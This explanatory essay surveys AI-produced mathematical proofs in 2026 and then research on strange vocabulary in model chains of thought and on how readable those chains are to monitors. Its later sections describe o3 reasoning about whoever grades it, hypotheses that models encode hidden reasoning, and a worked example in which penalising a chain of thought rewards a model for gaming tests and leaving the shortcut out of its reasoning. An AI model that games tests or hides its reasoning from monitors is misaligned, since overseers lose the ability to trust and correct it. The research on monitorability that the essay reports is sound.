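Alon and eight other mathematicians found precedents for most parts of the proof. Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from infinite class field towers in 1986. Other number theorists had constructed towers with stronger properties than the proof needs, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting argument much like the one that produces the special numbers. But nobody had let f grow without limit in a question about a flat surface. Most of the nine also give a personal assessment of the proof. Arul Shankar calls it very human, though extremely ingenious.

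The search for precedents matters because an earlier claim turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main database of these problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This time Bloom helped check the proof.

Sawin explains why experts had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take larger and larger regions of it. Every system then gives the same bound that Erdős got, so someone who tried a few would conclude that the choice of system makes no difference. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample of roughly this kind. He had thought of letting f grow, but he regarded it as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and neither he nor anyone else carried the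 idea through.

Bloom says a human would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems, and a good knowledge of class field theory to find the counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a team with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but that nobody had a particular reason to ask. On their account, the model's advantages were broad knowledge and patience. Tsimerman adds that a model may be able to work for longer "in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed.

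Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal, tried to make the question of difficulty more exact. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like

2^k + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible series. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally a one-bit hint, though Gowers counts it as worth more, since hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short here, and a good deal shorter than for the proof by which Guth and Katz settled a related problem of Erdős's.

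Gowers had first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Even so, he bet that models would soon solve problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

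### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. This proof is much harder to explain away.

The conjecture is about equations that each fix the difference between two unknown whole numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at some number p, as hours do on a clock. If p is 5, the equations x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 3 cannot all hold, because the first two make the last difference 2. When some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because once one unknown has a value, the equations give the others in turn. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a talk abstract in which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz states the conjecture that, for a large enough p, finding values that satisfy even 1 per cent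 of the equations is NP-hard when the best choice satisfies only 99 per cent. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

A good deal follows from this. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for a whole range of optimisation problems, it makes even a slight improvement on one of the main approximation methods NP-hard. (Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist, and is married to Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof since about 2009.)

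Proofs of this kind usually translate a problem known to be hard into a system of equations. The translation writes each value in an error-correcting code, a redundant form in which a few spot checks will expose a fake. The Hadamard code is a classic example. To encode 101, you compare it with every three-digit string of 0s and 1s, in order from 000 to 111. For each string, you write 1 if it and 101 both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. This gives 01011010. The code for any other three-digit message differs from it in exactly half the places.

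A noise test checks whether the answers to two nearly identical questions agree. The plain Hadamard code does badly on such a test. For the message 101, changing one digit of the question flips the answer two times out of three, so even a valid codeword would often fail. This gives some idea of why it is difficult to combine the Hadamard code with a noise test, and presumably why the new construction is so elaborate.

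Moshkovitz's first reaction, on the evening of the release, was that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called it a crazy recursive construction and "some alien craziness", unlike the codes people in the field normally use. She also thought a proof based on a more natural code might still exist. She found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from AI. When she wanted to know exactly what one component guaranteed, she asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, which pieced together the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

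By the end of October she had studied the proof closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and had given two whiteboard talks on it. Her abstract for the next talk describes the innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test", which she plans to describe fully in the second of two hours. She also finds some of the ingredients interesting in themselves, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Within about three and a half weeks, some of the best people in the field, with a model to help them read the proof, had described in familiar words a construction that had looked alien to a leading specialist. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess plans could likewise learn some that they had not found themselves.

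It is harder to say whether people would have found the proof by themselves. Minzer, a professor at MIT, had spent seven years on related questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), messages from colleagues on 11 September alerted him to rumours of OpenAI's result. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page manuscript. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they had completed the proof some months before and were still writing it up. They proved a weaker related statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and like OpenAI's proof, theirs used a new error-correcting code. Their result implies that even if a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, finding a valid colouring with any fixed larger number of colours is still NP-hard. People were evidently making progress on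 closely related problems with the same kind of tool. That makes it less likely that the full conjecture was beyond them, though the step from 4-to-1 games to unique games could have taken them decades.

### Unexpected answers and unexpected methods

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering the exponent, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.37117. In October OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 10,000, if we ignore constant factors, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, DeepMind's method three billion, and OpenAI's one billion. Aaronson writes that the new algorithm uses a completely different approach from the work that led to 2.37.

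The method at first covered matrices of complex numbers. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes a later extension to every field, meaning any number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to come down to 2 eventually. In November OpenAI proved that it can't. Any procedure built from the four arithmetical operations needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. One of the writers at Computational Complexity had thought 2.25 "pretty enough" to be the final answer, but admits that he had never even considered that somebody might prove it. (The proof does not cover procedures that work on the individual bits of the numbers.)

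Some proofs of 2026 reached an expected answer by a surprising method. Hardly any specialist doubted that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic cousin of the P versus NP problem. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the permanent seems to be far harder, and VP ≠ VNP confirms that no algebraic formula (strictly, no circuit) of manageable size computes it. One prominent research programme had approached the problem through algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof, which a computer has checked, uses essentially none. Computational Complexity explains that the proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of an idea of Volker Strassen's, then settles one by a rank argument and the other by diagonalisation, a much older technique. These techniques were familiar, but people had expected others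 to succeed.

The answer to Aaronson's own 2009 conjecture with Andris Ambainis was also unsurprising. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most of his colleagues never believed in. But an OpenAI proof about building quantum operations from a classical aid showed the opposite of what most of them expected.

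These cases, along with the October proof of L = BPL that Aaronson also singles out, count against the idea that models succeed mainly where a lucky counterexample is enough. L = BPL means that a computer with very little memory can't solve any more problems by making random choices. Researchers never seriously doubted that this was true, but a whole subcommunity had been trying to prove it. The distinction behind Gowers's relief in May stopped mattering within months, as he had suspected it might.

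Other successes extended an existing human result. The nth Busy Beaver number is the most steps that a program with n internal states can run on a simple kind of computer before it stops. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the value of the 8,000th can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. Before October 2026, the lowest number for which this had been shown was the 393rd, by Andrew Wade. Jeffrey Ketchersid then used agents running Anthropic's Claude to lower the record to the 335th, and Aaronson reports that a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements had lowered it to the 230th by 19 October.

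### Whether reinforcement learning deserves the credit

The companies disclose only part of what one would need to tell whether training on successful attempts put these proofs within a model's reach.

OpenAI said in May that it had used a general-purpose reasoning model, which it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given a system for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the researchers gave the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right, and that the model produced hundreds of pages of working. Alon and colleagues confirm that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought, which includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." According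 to Shankar, most of it is a search for a counterexample. It moves quickly through ideas from many areas and becomes methodical once it reaches the crucial one.

In August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000 and says that people wrote the manuscripts with the same model. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model failed to solve, and that in place of the original reasoning it published a document in which the model reconstructs how each proof was developed.

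A proof in September showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. This was a different kind of effort, which Aaronson describes as involving 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computation. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a dispute about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The dispute makes the proof a poor case for judging what a model can think of alone.

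The October results are more informative. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Aaronson reports hearing that the model tried about 4,000 problems, with about three hours of computation on each, and solved roughly one in ten.

These figures rule out the possibility that the results were lucky successes from an enormous number of tries. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving each problem, a single attempt at each of 4,000 problems would almost certainly solve none of them. An attempt of this length does contain many false starts, as the hundreds of pages in May show, but the model sorted through those itself. This counts against Thore Graepel's argument, in the discussion of AlphaGo, that a language model needs a separate search to get past its first guesses.

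Nobody has published the base model's success rate on the same problems. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, but that comparison tests the effect of longer thinking, not of training. The effect of training could be large, because gains in reliability compound over many steps, as they did in the small experiments. If a proof depends on 100 decisions in a row, raising the chance of getting each one right from 80 to 98 per cent would raise the success rate from about one in five billion to 13 per cent, near the rate Aaronson reports. Real proofs don't divide up so neatly, and a model can go back and repair a bad decision.

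People outside the companies also don't know what the training rewarded. Checking against known answers can't reward work on open problems, which have none, but a program that verifies whole proofs could in principle. If OpenAI used only problems with known solutions, the skill must have transferred to much harder problems, and that transfer would be far larger than any the small experiments found. Reinforcement learning probably contributed a great deal, since it is known to produce long, self-correcting chains of thought. But the proofs don't show how much of the success came from this training and how much from the vast amount of text the base model had already learned from.

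People also contributed the choice of problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reproduces a comment pointing out that two models already on sale could also prove one of the August results, the existence of a nonsofic group, once users directed them to it. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, contrasts the mathematician who chooses a few questions out of curiosity with a model working through entire lists. Some of the achievement may therefore be giving serious attention to thousands of problems, many of which had rarely received it.

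Nearly everything specialists have traced in the proofs so far is a new arrangement of known tools, as in the small experiments with invented functions. The code in the Unique Games proof is the strongest candidate for an exception, but Moshkovitz's name for it combines two old ideas. The best work of human mathematicians often combines known tools in new ways too, so this does little to distinguish the models from them.

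### True, but not yet understood

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. If the program accepts the last step, the theorem is true, even if no one has read the proof.

People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of formal proofs, explains that this takes experts who can read the code. He also says that some of the October files appeared to prove less than the accompanying papers did. A few days after the release, Lean versions covered about 42 per cent of the 722 papers. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a misplaced minus sign, the kind of mistake that a formal check catches.

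Lean does not help explain why a theorem is true. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper about a shape that tiles space without repeating, but found the paper needlessly hard to read. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, judged several papers in his area too vague for a person to verify. Litt suggested treating the whole release as something like raw data. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will improve the exposition and citations in future releases.

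How quickly people catch up depends partly on how the company publishes. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman announced faster algorithms for two classic problems, and the crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. Anthropic had paid them to work through the solution and write it up first, so their colleagues received a readable version. The unit distance proof shows how much this kind of work can simplify an argument. The model's version controlled many prime numbers at once. After reading it, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough, and the proof now takes a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could follow.

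The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is at the other extreme. Its primary source is Levent Alpöge's formal version in Lean, which is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read it. Of the proofs of 2026, it comes closest to being a thought too long for a human mind.

But the length of a formal proof is a poor measure of the ideas in it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof that takes 14,831 lines, even though it assumes two older theorems, and another version of the same argument takes about 33,000. At an extremely rough rate of five readable pages per 15,000 lines, 17 million lines would be fewer than 6,000 pages. That would be a very long proof, but a group of people could divide it up, and much of it may be routine.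 Only a readable account of the argument will show how much a person has to hold in mind to follow it.

Somebody also has to want to write and read such an account. In November, Computational Complexity published a conversation between its two writers, both theorists, loosely based on a real one. Neither has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One says he can't get excited about reading the new proofs, and that anyone who wants a related theorem could ask a model to adapt the old argument. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* opens with the opposite view, from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

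## Unfamiliar vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's models

The mathematicians who studied the proofs of 2026 mostly worked from finished papers. OpenAI rarely lets outsiders read its models' full chains of thought, but it has given access to Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models might secretly pursue goals of their own. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which included excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Some of them are close to unreadable. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, reproduces one in which o3 wonders how somebody will test its work, then writes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". (1a3orn is the pen name of a writer on AI.)

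### What the words seem to mean

The researchers found the unusual words by comparing o3's chains of thought with web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. When o3 answered science questions, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do. For "overshadow", the ratio was about 60,000, according to a comment under 1a3orn's later essay, *The Unintelligibility is Ours* (2026). The ratios are this large partly because the words are rare in ordinary writing. If "marinade" appeared once in ten million words on the web, o3 would use it about once in 1,200.

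Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who may have read more raw chains of thought than anyone else, gave a fuller account in a summer 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He estimates that the models use these words in ways that make good sense about a third of the time, and that the other uses don't seem to make much sense. His estimate is an impression from reading, not a count. The uses that make sense to him are the ones closest to ordinary English, which he points out are also the easiest to recognise.

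Some of the words are fairly easy to interpret. "Let's craft" usually appears when the model moves from its reasoning to the answer it will show the user. "Illusions" sometimes refers to a false appearance, such as seeming to pass a test. It doesn't consistently mean hiding something, though it never means something wholly unrelated. Schoen and his colleagues first hoped to compile a dictionary, but gave up because the meanings depended too much on context.

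The vocabulary changed during training, as Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's research blog. They studied versions of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever outside the task's scenario might be grading it. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. In the five tests they examined, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI".

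The long repetitions seem to come from the safety training that followed, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model directly on chains of thought. In a comment under *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, Schoen says that this training caused almost all of them, and that before it the text was odd but rarely got stuck in loops. If he is right, the most quoted passages are poor evidence of what rewarding correct answers does to a model's language, and the shift in the meaning of "watchers" is much better evidence.

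Later OpenAI models have similar habits. GPT-5 sometimes replaces the last word of a sentence with a space and quotation marks. But gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, does not use the strange vocabulary. Schoen regrets this because outsiders could otherwise have run experiments on the vocabulary.

### Six possible causes

1a3orn lists six explanations, which could all be partly true, and suggests how to tell them apart.

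| Why a model might write this way | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The new language works better for the task | Removing the odd words lowers accuracy a great deal |
| The words are leftovers that happened to accompany success | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| Filler helps the model break out of a rut | The words come in large blocks, and removing them does some harm |
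| The language drifts for no particular reason | Penalising non-standard language costs no accuracy |
| The model is hiding its reasoning from people | The words are more common where people are likely to be checking |
| Two learned habits clash | The words appear on unusual questions and do not increase much during training |

The large increase during o3's training is evidence against the idea that clashing habits are the main cause. The evidence that filler helps a model get unstuck is mostly anecdotal. In one excerpt, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, proposes to step back, and then reasons fairly clearly about what to answer. The model may have needed the interruption, or it may simply have got stuck and recovered.

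### Useful shorthand

Developers often give slightly less reward for longer chains of thought, because every token costs money. A model under this pressure might develop a compressed language that people would find hard to read. DeepSeek V3.2 looks like an example. Its developers used such a length penalty, and over a long chain the model drops verbs, leaves out spaces and abbreviates names.

In *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, 1a3orn found that a model's abbreviations in one puzzle took more tokens than the full words. The puzzle was about the order of events named after animals, and the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full word is a single token, while each abbreviation is two. A later passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model was apparently imitating people's notes, where using fewer letters does save effort.

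The occasional Chinese in these chains also seems to come from people. One chain contains 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*, so somebody typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. The model could have learned this mistake from text that people typed.

These findings concern DeepSeek's model, and o3's vocabulary is different, since "illusions" is not an abbreviation. But repeating a word ten times is hard to explain as a way to save tokens. Schoen also notes that the models often copy the whole question before they start, and concludes that they have plenty of room to spare. He still compares their reasoning to the notes on his phone, which made sense when he wrote them but would puzzle anyone else. Such shorthand can be useful to its writer even if it isn't especially compact.

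### Leftovers from successful attempts

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, so it can reinforce words that did nothing to help. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few games in red socks and then wears them to every important match.

GRPO encourages habits that appear in successful attempts and discourages those that appear in failures, so a useless habit will spread only if it is more common in the successes. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a hard problem, 100 short and 100 long. Ten of the short attempts succeed, as do 40 of the long ones. The model lapses into repetition in 5 per cent of the short attempts and half of the long ones, and the lapses have no effect on the result. About 41 per cent of the successful attempts then contain a lapse, compared with 23 per cent of the failures. Training will favour repetition because it tends to occur in long attempts,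 and making longer attempts does help the model succeed.

Caleb Biddulph calls the results "vestigial reasoning", by analogy with organs that a species no longer needs. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) supports the idea with an experiment that Andy Arditi ran on a model trained to judge loan applications. The model was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, it wrote an analysis before each decision and followed the rule 99.5 per cent of the time. When Arditi made it decide without writing an analysis, it still followed the rule in 73.6 per cent of cases, or 81.3 per cent when the instructions no longer asked for one.

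Biddulph concludes that the model had mostly stopped needing its analysis, and attributes the remaining loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The model may have needed the analysis more than this suggests. If half the applications deserved approval under the rule, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so without the analysis the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The experiment also tested a simple decision, whereas models use odd words on problems that require long reasoning.

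In a comment under 1a3orn's typology, Schoen quotes more direct evidence from a Meta report on training a programming model. Gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase again later, when some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them.

A commenter on Biddulph's essay objected that a length penalty should remove text that does nothing, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. OpenAI has not disclosed how strongly it penalised length, so it is unclear whether this objection counts against the explanation for o3.

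### Drift when nothing rewards standard English

People on an isolated island will gradually come to speak differently from everyone else, even if the new dialect is no better than the old one. The same could happen to a model when its reward depends only on the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this into mathematics. They define a model's drift as

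E[ Σ P(z, a | x) · log( P(z, a | x) / π(z, a | x) ) ]

where P is the probability that a human writer would respond to problem x with chain of thought z and answer a, π is the probability that the model would, and E is the average over problems. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model makes ordinary human responses less likely.

Sullivan and Koller prove that fine-tuning on a fixed set of worked solutions keeps drift below a finite limit, while rewarding only the answer sets no limit. The proof formalizes the point that a verifier would accept a page of symbols as long as the last line was right. They acknowledge that it shows drift is possible, not that it will happen.

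They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and better performance. The proof doesn't support this inference, because their definition counts greater accuracy as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and two models give exactly the reasoning people would write for each answer. One model is wrong in 1 per cent of attempts and the other in 0.01 per cent. Their drift scores are about 1.2 and 3.0, although both write ordinary English. A model that was never wrong would have infinite drift. Experiments are needed to show whether good performance requires strange language, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet run any that test this.

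They did test when drift occurs. They trained three small base models on GSM8K's school math problems, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by RLVR, with five runs of each. Then they cut off each chain of thought at ten different points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer from the partial chain alone, without seeing the problem.

Qwen2.5-1.5B already reached the right answer to about 61 per cent of the problems before training, though it often kept writing afterwards. Its chains were about equally readable after RLVR and after fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B started with 8 and 3 per cent right, and their chains were less readable after RLVR than after fine-tuning. Models from separate RLVR runs of these two also had more trouble reading one another's chains than the fine-tuned models did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.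 Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new, and that sharpening an existing ability leaves the language mostly unchanged.

This hypothesis is interesting, but it rests on only three models and one dataset. After RLVR, Llama solved only 23 per cent of the problems and Gemma 12 per cent, so their chains may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was confused. In one example, a model mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller read this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could equally be a mistake. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result, which weakens this objection, but two models can fail equally often in different ways. The task was also new only in a weak sense, because a base model that succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts would solve many of the problems in a few dozen tries.

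DeepSeek's reward for consistent language slightly reduced its model's accuracy in programming. Pushing a model back to ordinary language should not reduce accuracy if the drift is pointless, so drift alone may not fully explain the unfamiliar vocabulary.

Researchers disagree about whether drift is normal. In the discussion under *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, the commenter nostalgebrist points out that models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other companies write far more readable chains than o3, even though some are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, o3 was a peculiar product of OpenAI's training. Schoen replies that the other developers may have trained their models' chains to look tidy, either directly or by starting from examples cleaned up by people, as DeepSeek did for R1. nostalgebrist objects that if hidden tidying can explain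 every readable model, no observation could count against Schoen's view.

o3's training record shows that a model's words can change meaning when nothing keeps their meanings fixed. One company's models can't show how often this happens, and the other companies disclose too little to tell. Later OpenAI models may not be independent evidence, because 1a3orn suspects that they learned partly from o3's chains of thought and picked up its habits.

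### A hidden code

o3 used "marinade" more often on science questions than in tests of whether it would behave well. The word was 8,344 times as common as in web text on the science questions, and 6,943 times as common in the behavior tests. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen says the other terms were also more frequent on the science questions. This suggests that o3 was not using these words to hide its reasoning, since they should then be most common when it has something to hide.

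There is also no obvious reason why a model would learn to hide its reasoning if its reward never depended on the content of its chain of thought. Ordinary words would hide information better than "marinade", which attracts attention. A commenter under 1a3orn's typology gives the example of a plan that could be called "firm", "robust", "sound", "reliable" and so on. Choosing among eight such words could convey three bits of information in an ordinary sentence.

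Schoen thinks the vocabulary is somewhere between pure noise and a complex code, and would bet that it is much closer to noise. He worries more about chains of thought that read beautifully, because a developer may have trained them to look good. But unfamiliar vocabulary can make reasoning harder to read even if it isn't intended as a code. It took extensive manual reading to spot the models' words for graders. For the 2025 paper, the most time-consuming step was checking that the passages presented as misbehaviour had no innocent interpretation.

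### Taking the strange parts out

Most of these explanations differ over whether a model needs the strange text, which can be tested directly by removing it. Arun Jose tried this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). An AI judge looked for meaningless text in the chains of several models, including R1-Zero, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. A commenter under *The Unintelligibility is Ours* quotes the average scores, with higher numbers for less legible text: 4.6 for R1-Zero, 4.3 for R1, 3.8 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the smaller models distilled from R1. Surprisingly, R1 scored almost as badly as R1-Zero, despite how much DeepSeek did to make R1 readable. Some users who found R1 perfectly clear suspected that the companies hosting it had set it up wrongly, but Schoen thinks Jose has answered this objection.

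According to Sullivan and Koller, the models' accuracy fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts. They take this as a sign that the models could use text that people found meaningless. That counts against the simplest version of the leftovers theory, in which the words do nothing.

But a model's performance can depend on a word even when the model doesn't use the word's meaning. In the experiment on opening words, "Chicken" became a cue for careful reasoning, although the word itself contained no reasoning about the problem. Shortly before the study came out, Jose suggested in a comment under 1a3orn's typology that something similar may happen with the odd tokens. They may not be part of the reasoning, but in Jose's account each one gives the model another round of computation, which the model has learned to use. Jose added that this is hard to distinguish from a simpler possibility,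 that a model does worse when someone edits its text into a form it would never have written.

Replacing the strange passages with other filler of the same length would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the model needed the extra tokens but not those particular words. If only the original words restored accuracy, researchers would have reason to look for a meaning in them.

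### How to measure legibility

Counting rare words shows that a model's vocabulary is unusual, but not whether people can follow its reasoning. Asking a capable language model to judge this is more direct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate chains of thought from 0 to 4. A chain gets 4 if it is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the question, and 0 if it is gibberish or in another language. The judge also rates coverage, meaning whether the chain contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer, but neither score measures faithfulness.

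To check the judge, Emmons and colleagues spoiled good chains, for example by encoding them or replacing words with nonsense, and legibility fell to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum. They then tested five reasoning models on difficult problems, using only attempts that reached the right answer. Legibility ranged from 97.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B to 99.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 per cent, much better than Jose's judge rated it. Leaving out failed attempts may explain part of the difference, because models' reasoning often becomes confused before they fail. The test did not include o3.

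In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam. They then gave two small models each chain, cut off at progressively later points, and had them finish the problem. A chain's main score is the small models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points, so it is high if the reasoning helps early and keeps helping.

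OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81 per cent, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness to weaker models. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with 70 per cent accuracy, ranked first. Roytburg and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to be less useful to weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39, but much of this depends on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The correlation between the models' overall ranks is only −0.17, and it becomes +0.27 when those two are left out. DeepSeek-R1 was both accurate and useful to weaker models, so the results don't show that good reasoning has to be hard to follow.

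Emmons and colleagues' judge rated the same gpt-oss-120b 99.7 per cent legible. Both results can be right, because a chain can consist of clear sentences and still skip steps that a weak reader needs, as when a mathematician writes "it follows that" where a student would need another page. Longer chains generally helped the small models more, although length did not fully explain the ranking.

The weaker reader's difficulties matter in practice because companies use cheaper models to check the work of stronger ones. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether solutions were right. In mathematics, the small models judged more accurately when the solutions came from models whose chains had scored well on the first test. In science, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models did not know enough to check the facts. None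 of these tests involved human readers, and the chains that help a billion-parameter model may not be the ones a person finds clearest.

### Hard to read is not the same as beyond human thought

Readers who have managed to interpret the strange words have so far found familiar ideas. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* quotes a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and explains in plain English that only owners can merge. Schoen and his colleagues worked out that "watchers" referred to whoever might be checking, and the thought behind it was one that pupils commonly have in exams.

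They may be interpreting only the easy cases, as Schoen warns. The other two-thirds could in principle contain something that English has no words for. But people also fail to find meaning in text that has none, so failing to interpret a passage isn't evidence that it contains a deep thought. It would be much stronger evidence if a model could solve a problem only by using an unreadable passage, other filler didn't work in its place, and experts couldn't explain the step even after seeing the answer. Nobody has published such a case. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture did contain something new to mathematicians, but one of them called the accompanying chain of thought methodical at the crucial point.

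Length is a simpler obstacle for human readers. Schoen mentions a test of Anthropic's Mythos in which the chain of thought for a single attempt was about 100 million tokens long. Assuming three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read it, or about 20 months at eight hours every day. No single reader could keep up with many chains of that length, even in plain English.

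## What happened when Google's training penalised the written reasoning

A chain of thought can be in plain English and still leave out what a reader most needs to know. Suppose a model can't fix a broken program, so it changes the tests until the program passes. Anyone reading the chain can catch this if the model first writes "I'll just edit the tests", but the chain is no help if it contains three paragraphs about clean code instead. The second chain lacks what researchers call monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines this as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

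One remedy is to grade the chain of thought along with the answer. DeepSeek did this when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. A safety team may go further and penalise a model for writing about cheating, because it wants a model that doesn't even consider it. But the model can avoid that penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

### How a penalty can teach silence

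Suppose a model being trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a programming problem that is too hard for it. Four are honest and fail. The other four use a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem, and three of those discuss the shortcut in the chain of thought. Passing the tests earns 1 point. A grader takes the point away if it notices a shortcut, but it can't recognise this one from the code alone.

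| Attempts | Score if the grader reads the chain | Score if it sees only the code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 honest failures | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| 3 shortcuts, discussed openly | −0.38 | +1.00 |
| 1 shortcut, not mentioned | +2.65 | +1.00 |

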